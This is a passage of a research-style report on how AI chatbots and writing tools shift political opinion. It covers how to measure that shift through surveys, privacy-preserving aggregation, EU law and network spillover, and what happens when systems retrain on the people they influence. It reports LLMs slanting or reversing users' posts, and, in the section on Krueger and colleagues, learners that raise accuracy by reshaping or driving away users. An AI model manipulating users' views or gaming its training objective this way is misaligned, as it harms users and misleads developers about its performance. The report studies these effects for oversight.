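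Fresh and Shin therefore distinguish several effects, of which randomizing the chatbot identifies only some.

| Effect of | Question | Does randomizing the chatbot answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment | What happens to people who get this chatbot? | Yes |
| Policy | What happens if one system replaces another? | Yes, if each system stays the same throughout |
| One message | Would a different reply at this point have changed the outcome? | No |
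| The whole conversation | Would a different conversation have changed the outcome? | No |
| A feature, such as incivility | Does more of it change opinions more? | No |

To calculate a population penalty, a developer mainly needs to estimate how the policy, the set of rules by which a system produces its replies, affects the population's opinions. Randomly assigning participants to groups shows the whole distribution of opinion in each group, so the developer can compare standard deviations as well as means. But the comparison is unreliable if the company updates a model during the experiment, or if the model carries what it learned from one participant into conversations with others. It also assumes that people in one group don't influence people in the other.

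Training is harder because the scheme described earlier penalizes each conversation by how far it moved the user, and randomizing whole systems doesn't measure that. If users who receive a lot of flattery also change their minds more, the flattery may be the cause, or easily persuaded people may invite it.

Fresh and Shin suggest randomizing something closer to the thing of interest, such as the next reply at certain points in a conversation. The result applies only to those points, and the effect of a reply depends on what came before it. In their example, "I understand your concern about democratic institutions" may seem sincere after a respectful exchange and patronizing after a dismissive one. A developer can estimate the effect for each type of conversation and then average over them. Suppose a flattering reply moves opinion by 0.10 points in heated conversations and 0.01 in calm ones.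 If a fifth of conversations are heated, the average effect is 0.028, but if half are, it is 0.055.

### Inferring opinions from behaviour

Companies already have clicks, posts and chat logs, which cost less than surveys and cover far more people. But this data may not reflect what people believe. People click on articles that annoy them, and a student may ask an assistant for arguments against abortion because a teacher assigned that side of a debate.

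Researchers usually train classifiers to turn text into numbers. Tsirtsis and colleagues built five per topic to score opinion in social media posts from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). Each classifier measures how closely a post resembles typical posts for and against, and the final score is an average that gives more weight to the more accurate classifiers. The score reflects the classifiers' confidence that a post is in favour, which isn't necessarily how strongly the writer feels. The classifiers were inadequate for the explanations that X's chatbot Grok attached to posts, because many of these were neutral, so the researchers used another language model to judge them instead. They suggest involving human participants to reduce the effect of scoring errors.

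A known error rate is fairly easy to correct for. If a classifier labels 80% of supporters and 80% of opponents correctly, a rise in support from 50% to 54% appears as a rise from 50% to 52.4%. Dividing the observed change by 0.6 recovers the true 4-point rise, although detecting the smaller change takes nearly three times as many people.

Errors that differ between the arms are more serious. Suppose AI-polished posts state their position more clearly, so that the classifier recognizes 90% of supporters in the AI arm but still only 80% of opponents. Measured support would be 55% instead of 50%, even though nobody had changed their mind. The developer therefore needs a hand-labeled sample of posts from each arm to calculate separate error rates.

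A classifier can't score the opinions of people who say nothing. In Sarkar and Hadfield's model, the moderates who fall silent tend to believe that others are extreme. Their paper also cites a meta-analysis of 66 studies, which found that people's willingness to express an opinion is related to what they think others believe, both online and offline. People may also decline to answer a survey or answer dishonestly, but a survey can at least invite a random sample, including people who never post.

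Behavioural data are still useful as an early warning. If scores from posts start to diverge between the arms, the developer can run a survey to check whether opinions have diverged too.

### Measuring opinion without recording individuals

Inferring political opinions from chat logs would create a record of what millions of people think about abortion or their government, which hackers could steal or a government could demand. EU data protection law puts political opinions in a special category with stricter rules. Telling users about the inference might also make them more guarded, which would reduce the accuracy of the measurements.

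A population penalty doesn't need such a record. For one question on a five-point scale, the developer needs only five totals per arm. Correcting for inconsistent answers requires a table of 25 totals, one for each combination of first and second answers. Users' devices can combine their answers through secure aggregation, which adds random numbers that cancel out in the total, so the developer never sees an individual answer.

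Totals can still reveal individual answers. Anyone who knows the total for ten people and the total for nine of them can work out the tenth person's answer. Differential privacy prevents this by adding a little random noise to each published result, so that changing one person's answer can alter the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. A smaller ε gives stronger protection.

Adding noise to protect privacy reduces accuracy only slightly for large groups. Among 6,300 people on a scale from 0 to 10, one person can change the average by at most 0.0016 points. For ε = 1, a standard method adds noise with an SD of about 0.002 points to the average. If opinions have an SD of 2 points, the ordinary sampling error is 0.025, more than ten times as large. Protecting a single person's answer to the same degree would require noise with an SD of 14 points, which would make the answer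 useless. A developer could still publish the total of a per-user penalty privately, but a system, perhaps the user's own device, would first have to calculate each person's change.

If users don't trust the company to add the noise, their devices can add it before sending anything. For a yes-or-no question with ε = 1, each device reports the true answer 73% of the time and the opposite answer 27% of the time. A shift of 0.05 SDs near the midpoint raises support from 50% to 52%. Detecting this shift takes about 9,800 people per arm with truthful answers and 46,000 with randomized ones, which is feasible on a large platform.

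Each survey weakens the protection of the people who take part, so the developer should sample different users each time. None of these methods protects the population as a whole. A company that knows how opinion is moving in each region could use that knowledge to steer opinion there, even if it knows nothing about any one person.

### Who has to measure, and who can

Companies can run these surveys voluntarily. In the EU, the closest thing to a legal duty to run them is Article 34 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2022), the Digital Services Act (DSA). It requires very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess the systemic risks of their services. According to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, these include "any actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse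 and electoral processes". Companies must carry out the assessment every year and before launching features likely to have a critical impact on these risks.

Since August 2026, the DSA's strictest rules have also covered ChatGPT. The European Commission has given OpenAI until January 2027 to comply (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The designation treats ChatGPT as a search engine, and its search function has 159.1 million users in the EU. It is less clear whether OpenAI must also assess chats that involve no search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, see a case for treating the chat function as one of the "related systems" that Article 34 covers.

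Article 40 gives outsiders some ability to check by letting national regulators approve researchers, who may then request data for studying systemic risks. Such access previously depended on companies' voluntary initiatives, according to *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) from the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) lists examples of what researchers can request, including what individual users saw, how the company personalized recommendations, and the results of A/B tests, which compare versions of a product on random groups of users. Regulators can require researchers to work with sensitive data in a secure environment, and companies can't automatically refuse a request on commercial grounds.

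These rules give access to existing data, so a company may object that the data a researcher wants don't exist. A company that tests for clicks but never surveys opinions would have no opinion data to share. According to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the EU’s Digital Services Act Delegated Act on Data Access*, it is also unclear whether researchers can obtain inferred data, which would include opinions a company has inferred from behaviour. Researchers could recruit and survey their own participants, as Gauthier and colleagues did without X's involvement, but that limits the sample to the people they can afford to pay.

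### Does EU law cover unintended opinion shifts?

Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that the law probably doesn't cover the biases they found in AI-edited posts. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Since August 2025, Article 55 has required the developers of such models to evaluate them and reduce the risks. But Tsirtsis and colleagues think biasing a user's text is unlikely to count as a systemic risk. The examples they emphasize are disinformation and illegal, false or discriminatory content that spreads at scale. The Act also classes systems intended to influence elections as high-risk, but this excludes a writing tool that influences them by accident.

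In their view, the DSA is also inadequate. An AI that biases users' posts could harm civic discourse, but nobody has yet shown that it does, and judges might not accept such bias as a systemic risk when the posts are neither false nor misleading.

Both laws can be read more broadly. Article 34 of the DSA covers foreseeable effects as well as actual ones and doesn't require intent or falsehood. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk also includes foreseeable negative effects on society as a whole. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the DSA's concern with algorithmic amplification applies directly to how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites its sources, and that this matters especially for effects on civic discourse and elections. On this reading, the main obstacle is proving that an effect is negative. A survey can show that an assistant moved average opinion by 0.05 SDs, but not that the change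 was for the worse. The case would be easiest to make for a shift large enough to reverse a close vote, especially if the company knew about it and did nothing.

Practice so far is closer to the narrow reading. The Commission's case against TikTok over the Romanian election concerns recommender systems, but EFF, a digital rights group, quotes the Commission as focusing on coordinated manipulation and political advertising. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) criticizes the first report of the European Board for Digital Services, a group of national regulators, for including only risks that have already materialized. Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration* found no substantive progress on civic discourse and elections in platforms' second round of reports, from November 2025.

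AlgorithmWatch (2023) pointed out that the DSA gives companies little guidance on how to carry out an assessment. A company could therefore describe its policies on disinformation at length without asking a random sample of its users what they think. The Commission could close this gap without a new law by asking companies to compare the means and standard deviations of randomized groups' answers to a few questions that the companies didn't choose.

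## Counting effects on people who do not use the system

A survey that compares an AI system's users with non-users can show no difference even when the system has changed everyone's opinions. People who never open a chatbot still read posts that others wrote with one, so some of the influence reaches the comparison group too. A developer who wants to penalize the whole effect has to estimate how influence spreads beyond users and then decide whose opinions to count.

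### The slant in edited posts

Tsirtsis and colleagues first measured how language models change people's posts. They gave nine models from five families short texts written by people on 13 contested topics, including abortion, gun control and school uniforms. They asked the models to improve Twitter posts and to turn single sentences from the web into posts, in both cases keeping the user's voice and meaning. The first task resembles one that LinkedIn's writing tool performed for more than two years before the company withdrew it.

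The bias of an edit is y − x, where x is the opinion in the original text and y the opinion in the edited one, both on a scale from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). The researchers used balanced sets of posts for and against, so a model that only made every post more emphatic would have an average bias of about zero. Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, on average shifted the Twitter posts towards "in favour" on five of six topics and towards "against" on atheism. Models from the other families had largely similar biases. A model's stated opinion is a poor guide to its bias, because the two were only moderately correlated (r = 0.41) and had opposite directions on atheism.

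The main results exclude edits that reversed the author's stance, on the assumption that hardly anyone would publish them. Such edits were common. Gemma turned 61% of the posts opposing feminism into posts supporting it, and 0.4% of the supporting posts into opposing ones. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the only proprietary model, the figures were 19% and 0.9%. Sarcasm explains some of the reversals. One post mocked alarm about melting ice and ended with #climatechangehoax, and a model rewrote it as a call for climate action.

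Those scores came from classifiers, but *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) used human raters. In its main study, 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs about political proposals, then edited an AI's version until it reflected their opinion. Another 10,017 people rated the paragraphs without knowing which ones involved AI. On a scale from 0 to 100, writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident when they used AI. They also seemed more alike, with the standard deviation of their perceived confidence falling from 24.1 to 20.5.

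The writers did little to prevent this distortion, changing the AI's text in only 23% of cases and preferring it to their own in 63%. Warnings about distortion made no reliable difference, and telling the model to preserve the writer's stance didn't significantly help. In a later study, readers found AI writing more persuasive when it distorted more. The influence can therefore reach people who never used the AI, though the experiment didn't follow it further through a network.

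### How a network amplifies a small edit

To work out what happens next, Tsirtsis and colleagues put an AI between the people in a Friedkin–Johnsen model, so that each person responds to the edited versions of others' opinions. In the version they solve exactly, the AI turns an opinion x into:

f(x) = m·x + (1 − m)·ν

Here ν is the AI's neutral point, the one opinion it leaves unchanged, and m is the share of the original opinion that the edit keeps. With m = 0.9, every post moves 10% of the way to ν. This is like giving everyone an invisible neighbour whose opinion is always ν.

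The one-off bias is the average change from editing everyone's initial opinion once, which is (1 − m) times the distance from the initial average to ν. Once opinions have settled, the population's average has moved by:

shift = (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)) × one-off bias

As before, λ is people's stubbornness, the weight they give to their initial opinion. The fraction above is the amplification factor, and it comes from adding up successive rounds of influence, each smaller than the last. In the first round, readers absorb a share 1 − λ of the bias. They then write slightly different posts, the AI lets through a share m of that difference, and their readers absorb 1 − λ of what gets through. Each round therefore adds m(1 − λ) times as much as the round before.

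The formula holds only if everyone is equally stubborn, everyone posts through the AI, and each person exerts as much total influence as they receive. Friends who influence each other equally meet the last condition, but a celebrity with millions of followers doesn't.

Amplification occurs only when m(1 − λ) is greater than λ. If people give at least half the weight to their initial opinion, the network weakens the bias, whatever the AI does. For people as stubborn as E in the earlier example, with λ = 0.8, the final shift is less than a quarter of the one-off bias. With λ = 0.2 and m = 0.9, it is 2.9 times the bias. How much to worry about amplification therefore depends heavily on λ, which is hard to measure outside a laboratory. The fading of persuasion in Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up suggests that λ isn't very low.

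Tsirtsis and colleagues concentrate on the average opinion, but their equations also imply that an AI can homogenize opinion across separate groups. Suppose two towns with no contact have average opinions of 0.2 and 0.6. Everyone posts through an AI with ν = 0.7 and m = 0.9, and λ is 0.2. The averages settle at about 0.34 and 0.63, so the gap shrinks from 0.4 to 0.29. Röttger and colleagues' readers perceived AI as making both sides more extreme. An AI that did so would fit a value of m above 1, which the proofs exclude, and could widen the gap.

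### When users and non-users move together

A small example in the same model, with λ set to 0.2, shows why comparing users with non-users can fail. Everyone starts with an opinion of 0.4 and reads an equal mix of everyone's posts. Half the people post through an AI that moves each post 10% of the way to 0.7.

1. Users' posts appear at 0.43 and non-users' posts at 0.40, so the average post is at 0.415.
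2. Everyone reads that mix, and everyone moves to 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.415 = 0.412.
3. The next posts start from 0.412, the AI raises half of them again, and everyone moves to 0.421.
4. Opinions stop changing at 0.45. The average post is then at 0.4625, and 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.4625 is 0.45.

Users and non-users both end at 0.45, so an experiment that assigned the AI at random would find no difference between them, however many people took part, even though everyone had moved by 0.05. The one-off bias averaged only 0.015 over all the posts, so the network multiplied it by 3.3.

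Zero is correct if the question is only whether posting through the AI changes the poster's own opinion. In this model it doesn't, because people respond only to what they read. The Cornell experiments with biased autocomplete found that real writers also respond to their own drafts, so a comparison of real people would probably show some difference. It would still miss any part of the shift that the two groups shared.

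If the developer takes the non-users as the baseline, a population penalty is zero too. Switching from one kind of penalty to the other therefore doesn't solve the problem, which comes from the choice of comparison group.

### The simulation on a Twitter network

Real networks don't meet the formula's conditions, so Tsirtsis and colleagues also ran a simulation on part of Twitter, with 81,306 accounts and about 1.8 million real follower links. Each user started with a simulated opinion near 0.25 or near 0.75. A fixed share of users posted through Gemma 3 12B, and the researchers replaced the straight-line f with curves fitted to the model's actual edits on each topic.

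On abortion, with 60% of users posting through the AI, the long-run shift in average opinion was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. The shift was largest when the two sides were almost equal in size and the AI favoured the smaller one, and it grew as users became less stubborn. Networks from Facebook and Google Plus gave similar results.

The ratio of 8.9 is the highest across the settings the researchers tried, not an estimate for a real platform. Under the simple formula, a ratio that high would require λ to be about 0.1 or less, meaning that people weigh what they read at least nine times as heavily as their initial opinion. Tsirtsis and colleagues call for a large study with real users to measure the effect directly.

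In the Twitter simulations, some individuals' opinions kept changing after the average had settled. A per-user penalty that added up everyone's changes would therefore have kept growing after a penalty on changes in the average had stopped growing.

### Grok's explanations on X

AI can also change how readers see a post that someone wrote without its help. X has a feature called "Explain this post", in which its chatbot Grok gives short pieces of context. Tsirtsis and colleagues reproduced the feature from X's published instructions and applied it to 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts. They collected five answers per post, each with three claims, for a total of 1,170 claims.

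For pro-choice posts, 35% of Grok's claims supported the post's position and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, more than half supported the post's position and 4% opposed it. The researchers estimate that Grok was 24 percentage points more likely to support a pro-life post than a pro-choice one, with a 95% credible interval from 9 to 38.

They then removed each of X's four guidelines in turn. Without the one on "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary", Grok had no statistically significant bias in either supporting or opposing posts. A platform can therefore change the slant of its explanations, and perhaps its readers' opinions, by editing one sentence. The audit didn't test whether readers' opinions changed, and it covered only one topic, using posts from 2016.

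This feature also makes it harder to say who counts as a user. The person who taps the button uses Grok, but the author whose post Grok explains may never have used it.

### Randomizing communities and modelling exposure

Ordinary randomized tests assume no interference, meaning that each person's outcome depends only on their own assignment. This is reasonable for a blood-pressure drug, since one patient's pill doesn't affect another patient, but not for a vaccine, which also protects the recipient's neighbours. *Randomization tests for model specification in causal inference under network interference* (2026) notes that many other settings violate this assumption.

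One remedy is to assign whole communities. If half the people in one town post through the AI and nobody in another town does, the towns in the small case settle at 0.45 and 0.40, and comparing them gives the full effect of 0.05. Online communities have no official borders, so *Graph cluster randomization* (2013) uses an algorithm to group closely connected accounts and assigns each group together. If a coin toss decides for each person separately, someone with ten friends has about a one in 2,000 chance of having the AI along with all ten of them. If all eleven are in one cluster, the chance is one in two.

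However, even a small amount of contact between clusters can greatly distort the measured effect. Suppose 10% of what people in each town read comes from the other town. The first town then settles at 0.438 and the second at 0.415, so the measured effect is 0.023, less than half the true one. If only 1% comes from the other town, the measured effect is 0.046. Statisticians are still working on estimators for this problem. *A General Exposure-Mapping-Agnostic Framework for Causal Inference under Interference* (2026) proposes one and tests it on simulated networks with different amounts of contact between clusters.

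Assigning communities also requires more people, because neighbours resemble each other and each additional person from a community adds less information. The earlier estimate for detecting a shift of 0.05 SDs was 6,300 people per arm. If the correlation between opinions within a community is 0.02 and the developer surveys 50 people in each, that number roughly doubles, to 12,500 people in 250 communities per arm.

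Another remedy is to measure how much of the influence reaches each person. An exposure mapping replaces the full list of who has the AI with one or two numbers per person, such as the share of the posts they read that an AI has edited. *Higher-order Spillover Effects Under Partial Interference* (2026) gives the usual definition of a spillover effect, which compares average outcomes at two levels of exposure while a person's own assignment stays the same. A developer could create such differences by giving the AI to a different share of people in each community. In the small case, the results would be:

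| Share of people posting through the AI | Where users and non-users settle | Movement from 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.400 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.406 | 0.006 |
| 25% | 0.427 | 0.027 |
| 50% | 0.450 | 0.050 |
| 100% | 0.486 | 0.086 |

Within any one community, users and non-users are the same. Comparing non-users across communities reveals the effect.

The answer can be wrong if the mapping is wrong. For example, a developer might count how many of a person's friends use the AI when what matters is how often those friends post. *Randomization tests for model specification in causal inference under network interference* cites a distinction between using a mapping to define the effect the researcher wants to know, which is a matter of choice, and using it to describe how influence works, which can be wrong. *A Design-Based Approach to Testing and Inference in (Quasi-)Experiments with Spillovers*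 (2026) develops tests of whether a proposed mapping fits the observed outcomes, using only the known random assignment. *On Evolution-Based Models for Experimentation Under Interference* (2025) tracks how outcomes change over time after a random assignment, without reconstructing the network. That may suit a developer who can't see who reads whom on other companies' platforms.

### Votes that spread through Facebook

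The best-known measurement of spillover on a real network comes from *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012). The experiment included every adult American who opened Facebook on the day of the 2010 US congressional elections. According to National Geographic's *A 61-million-person experiment on Facebook*, 98% of them saw a "social message" that encouraged them to vote. The researchers matched about 6 million users to public voting records and estimated that the message brought about 60,000 people to the polls directly and another 280,000 through their friends. Only close friends, who interacted often on Facebook, had a detectable influence.

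Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, repeated the experiment at the 2012 presidential election and matched 15 million users to voting records. Seeing the messages raised a person's own likelihood of voting by 0.24 percentage points. Each close friend who saw a banner at the top of the page raised it by a further 0.10 points. To check that the second figure wasn't chance, the researchers kept the friendships fixed, reshuffled who had seen the banner, and recalculated the effect for each of 1,000 reshuffles. The real figure was larger than 99% of the reshuffled ones. News feed stories about friends who had voted had no detectable effect on the friends of people who saw them.

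People had about five close friends on average, so the indirect effect was about 0.5 points, twice the direct one. Nearly everyone in the experiment saw the banner, so even people who saw no messages had friends who had seen it. Comparing them with people who saw the messages therefore missed about two thirds of the effect. Jones and colleagues estimated that the messages produced about 90,000 votes directly and 180,000 indirectly.

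Voting once is different from changing one's opinion, and the direct effect was too small to distinguish from chance in the simplest analysis. But the experiments show that spillover can be larger than the direct effect, and that it depends on how close people are and where a message appears. No comparable experiment has measured how AI-edited opinions spread through a real network.

### Simulations of AI in group discussion

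So far, most evidence on AI in groups comes from simulations in which language models also play the people. In *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* by Grisold and Schneider (2026), simulated people discussed 50 controversial statements over several rounds, and in most settings they also consulted an AI. Across a reported 50,000 group discussions, the researchers measured how far the final average rating, on a five-point scale, was from that of groups without AI.

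An AI instructed to be neutral changed ratings by 0.07 points in mixed groups and by 0.12 in groups of similar people. Grisold and Schneider suggest that similar people push each other towards extremes and that a neutral voice moderates them. The effect was strongest when the AI knew the person's profile and took a side. In mixed groups, an AI that disagreed changed ratings by 0.12 points without the profile and by 0.21 with it. These figures measure the size of changes but not their direction, so random variation between runs adds to them, and even an AI with no influence would score above zero.

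*LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* reports runs with 80 AI agents arguing against the majority, as well as one in which a single AI agent joined 50 simulated people. When nobody could see the single agent's posts, 10.4% of the people ended up on its side. The share rose to 23.4% when half could see them and to 42.9% when everyone could. But in a separate test with 200 people, 5 or even 20 AI agents had no detectable effect. The two results are hard to reconcile unless visibility matters far more than the number of agents, so neither gives a reliable estimate of how much AI participation it takes to shift opinions.

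All these simulations find that AI can shift a group, but they don't independently confirm the theory behind the amplification formula. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) reproduces the anchoring of the Friedkin–Johnsen model, but its design builds that anchoring in by keeping each agent's initial stance in view throughout. Tsirtsis and colleagues likewise assume a rule for how people respond. Language models playing people may also be easier to persuade than people are, or be persuaded by different things. The simulations are most useful for choosing what to vary in a real experiment, such as how similar the members of a group are and how many of them see the AI's posts.

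### Whose opinions a penalty should count

A developer could count effects on users only, on everyone equally, or on everyone in proportion to their exposure, which is the share of a person's reading that the AI has edited. The table applies these three rules to the small case, scaled up to a million people, and shows the total movement each rule counts, in points on the scale from 0 to 1.

| Rule | Half the people use the AI | 5% use it |
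|---|---|---|
| Users only | 25,000 | 290 |
| Everyone equally | 50,000 | 5,900 |
| Everyone, weighted by exposure | 25,000 | 290 |

Counting only users is the worst choice when a few people write for many. If 5% of people use the AI, this method ignores 95% of the shift in opinion. It would also give a company an incentive to seek influence through a few widely read accounts, because their readers wouldn't be counted.

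Weighting by exposure gives the same totals here as counting only users, because it discounts people whose opinions have moved just as far as anyone's. It seems fairer, since a company has more responsibility for people it reaches often, but it also misses indirect influence. Suppose that, in the case where half the people use AI, one person reads only non-users' posts. Those non-users have moved to 0.45, so this person moves to 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.44. Weighting by exposure ignores that shift because the person's exposure is zero, even though their vote counts as much as a heavy user's in an election.

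A population penalty should therefore count everyone equally, and the population should be the people who share the decision at stake, such as a country's voters. A per-user penalty can cover only users if its purpose is to protect them from the system they use. Exposure is still needed to estimate the total effect and divide responsibility for it. If two companies' models each edited a quarter of the posts in the small case, with the same slant, each would be responsible for half of the 0.05.

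The same reasoning changes the penalty for a single edit during training. In the small case, half the population's edits produce an average movement of 0.05, so each user's edits cause 0.1 points of total movement, twice the change in that user's own opinion. A penalty based only on the change in the user would be half as large as it should be, and would fall much further short for someone with a large following.

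A company could object that it shouldn't answer for what people read in other people's posts, particularly when the authors approved every word. Authors often did approve, and in Röttger and colleagues' study, 52% of those who preferred the AI's text said it reflected their opinion better than their own text did. But most writers also disliked the idea of AI making their politics seem more extreme, and an author's approval doesn't mean that readers approved. The objection is right that the penalty shouldn't cover persuasion the author would have achieved unaided, so the penalty should compare a network that reads the edited posts with the same network reading the originals.

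Counting everyone also changes who the developer has to survey. The developer can reach its users through its own app, but to reach everyone else, it needs a polling firm to survey a random sample of the public in communities with different levels of AI use.

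## Handling feedback when the system retrains on the people it influences

Developers regularly retrain recommenders and language models on new data, much of it from people who have used an earlier version. This data partly reflects the system's influence, and the next version learns from it. That influence may level off or keep growing, depending largely on how firmly people hold to the views they had before the system arrived.

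### A model that changes what it predicts

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) study predictions that change the outcomes they predict. For example, if a bank predicts that a customer will probably default, it charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Machine learning usually assumes that the population stays the same whichever model θ is deployed. Perdomo and colleagues instead let the population depend on the model, and write D(θ) for the population that results from deploying θ. The performative risk of θ is its loss on D(θ).

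A model is performatively stable if no other model would predict better on the population it has produced, so retraining on that population returns the same model. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, when each model is judged on the population it would produce.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin whose chance of heads depends partly on the forecast. Suppose the chance is 70% when the forecast is 50%, and rises by 0.2 percentage points for each percentage point the forecast rises.

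| Forecast | Chance of heads | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 70%, ignoring the feedback | 74% | 0.194 |
| 75%, stable | 75% | 0.188 |
| 83%, optimal | 77% | 0.183 |

The optimal forecast is overconfident by nearly seven points, but it has the lowest error because it makes the coin more predictable. If the forecast were about voters instead of a coin, a developer who aimed for the performative optimum would reward the model for shifting their opinions.

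Retraining is safer in this respect but doesn't always settle. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

Here ε limits how strongly the population responds to a change in the model. The Wasserstein distance between the populations produced by two models is at most ε times the difference between the models' parameters. γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and β limits how fast its slope can change. For squared error on a single number, γ and β are equal, so people must move by less than the model does. Without such a limit, retraining can cycle without settling. In one counterexample, everyone's outcome is 0 if the model predicts at least one half and 1 if it predicts less, so the retrained model alternates between 1 and 0.

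A stable model can appear accurate even when it has changed the outcome. The 75% forecast exactly matches what happens, but the chance would have been 70% with an uninformative forecast. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a model can actively shape its data and still make predictions that are computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes. The developer therefore can't detect the shift by checking forecasts against outcomes, or by checking whether the model still changes when retrained. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) separates the effect of retraining, which is near zero for a stable model, from the effect of deploying a model at all. It points out that Perdomo and colleagues' framework can't define the second effect because the framework doesn't include a case without a deployed model.

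### Refitting a model to its own users

A small linear example shows what happens to opinions. Suppose a population's average opinion is m₀ before any model exists. In each round, people form their opinions by starting from their original ones and moving a fraction e of the way to the model's position θ. The developer then refits the model to their new average, but the training procedure adds a constant bias b:

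m(t) = (1 − e) · m₀ + e · θ(t)

θ(t+1) = m(t) + b

When the model stops changing, θ = (1 − e) · m₀ + e · θ + b. Collecting the terms gives (1 − e)(θ − m₀) = b, so the model's final error, measured against the original population, is:

θ − m₀ = b / (1 − e)

If each round of retraining adds a bias b and people move a fraction e of the way to the model, each round feeds back a fraction e of the previous error. The total error is then b(1 + e + e² + …), or b/(1 − e), and the population's average ends up e·b/(1 − e) from where it began. The final error is 1.25 times the bias if people move a fifth of the way to the model, and ten times the bias if they move nine tenths of the way.

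This result depends on people staying anchored to their original opinions. If they start each round from their current opinions instead, the average rises by e·b every round and never settles. The table compares the two cases for a population with an average of 5 and an SD of 2, with e = 0.2 and b = 0.5.

| Round | Anchored: model | Anchored: average | Anchored: SD | Unanchored: model | Unanchored: average | Unanchored: SD |
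|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.50 | 5.10 | 1.60 | 5.50 | 5.10 | 1.60 |
| 2 | 5.60 | 5.12 | 1.60 | 5.60 | 5.20 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 5.62 | 5.12 | 1.60 | 5.70 | 5.30 | 1.02 |
| 10 | 5.63 | 5.13 | 1.60 | 6.40 | 6.00 | 0.21 |

With anchoring, the SD falls by a fifth in the first round and then stays constant, whereas without anchoring it falls by a fifth every round. Perdomo and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover the unanchored case, because it assumes that a given model produces the same population whenever it is deployed.

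A developer who compared the model with the current average would find a gap of 0.4 to 0.5 in every round of both cases. Removing the bias would close that gap and stop the average from moving, but the SD would fall exactly as before. The model would even seem to improve, because people's opinions would differ less. If it used the average to predict each person's opinion, its mean squared error would fall from 4 to 0.05 over ten unanchored rounds.

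### Gaining accuracy by changing the users

The model in that example doesn't learn to influence people. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines when a learning system does. The paper uses "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs. A news recommender trained to predict clicks could cause one by making its users' tastes more predictable or by driving away the users it predicts badly. The paper calls the incentive to do this hidden if the system wouldn't learn to act on it, for instance because training rewards only the current step.

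They built two very simple tests. In the first, a system predicts two random numbers that average zero, so the best current prediction is zero for both. But predicting more than 0.5 for one makes the other easier to predict in the next round. The second is a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns more now, but cooperating earns more later.

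In experiments by Krueger and colleagues, ordinary short-sighted learners almost always ignored the long-term gain from making later rounds easier. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, the learners often sacrificed current performance for that gain. Their reward was the same as before, but selecting learners by their results had revealed the incentive to make later rounds easier.

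The researchers then simulated a news recommender. Showing a topic always increased a user's interest in it, and users became more or less loyal depending on how much they liked what they saw. Over 20 trials, population-based training raised accuracy faster than ordinary training, but it also changed users' interests and the mix of users faster. The user base typically shrank to a single type within a few hundred steps. A developer who surveyed only the remaining users could mistake the others' departure for persuasion. Among recommenders less than 60% accurate, however, population-based training caused less shift than ordinary training. Some shift was built into the simulation, so it shows only that the training method can increase it.

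The proposed remedy, context swapping, rotates learners among several copies of the environment so that no learner benefits from the changes it has made. It largely worked in the two simple tests but not in the recommender simulation.

### What retraining does in recommender simulations

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) uses a simulation to isolate the effect of retraining. In it, 100 simulated users with fixed preferences chose from lists ranked by several kinds of recommender. Some recommenders trained once, after 50 rounds of choices. Others trained after ten rounds and then again in every round, using choices that their own earlier lists had influenced.

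In the simulation, the homogeneity of two users' choices was the number of items both had chosen divided by the number either had chosen. The baseline was an ideal recommender that knew exactly what each user would value. When a recommender was trained only once, similar users' choices became slightly more alike than under the baseline, but the difference faded. With repeated training, the difference kept growing for every recommender except the random one, and users were no better off. The users who benefited least from their recommendations tended to be the most homogenized. Because users' preferences were fixed, the simulation shows their choices converging, not their opinions.

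Later models let opinions change too, and some find that the loop pushes people towards extremes. *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (Rossi, Polderman and Frasca, 2019) models one user, whose opinion lies between −1 and 1, and a recommender that offers articles at either end of that range. The user's opinion changes by the same rule as in Lanzetti and colleagues' later model. The user clicks more often on articles that agree with them, and the recommender mostly offers articles from whichever side has received more clicks per article.

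Suppose a user's opinion starts at 0.2 and updates to a weighted average of the initial opinion (weight 0.2), the current opinion (0.6) and the article (0.2). If the recommender shows only positive articles, the user's opinion settles at 0.6, and the chance of a click rises from 60% to 80%. If one article in ten is negative instead, the opinion averages 0.5 and the chance of a click is 70%. Rossi and colleagues find that, in general, the better the recommender is at earning clicks, the more it affects opinion.

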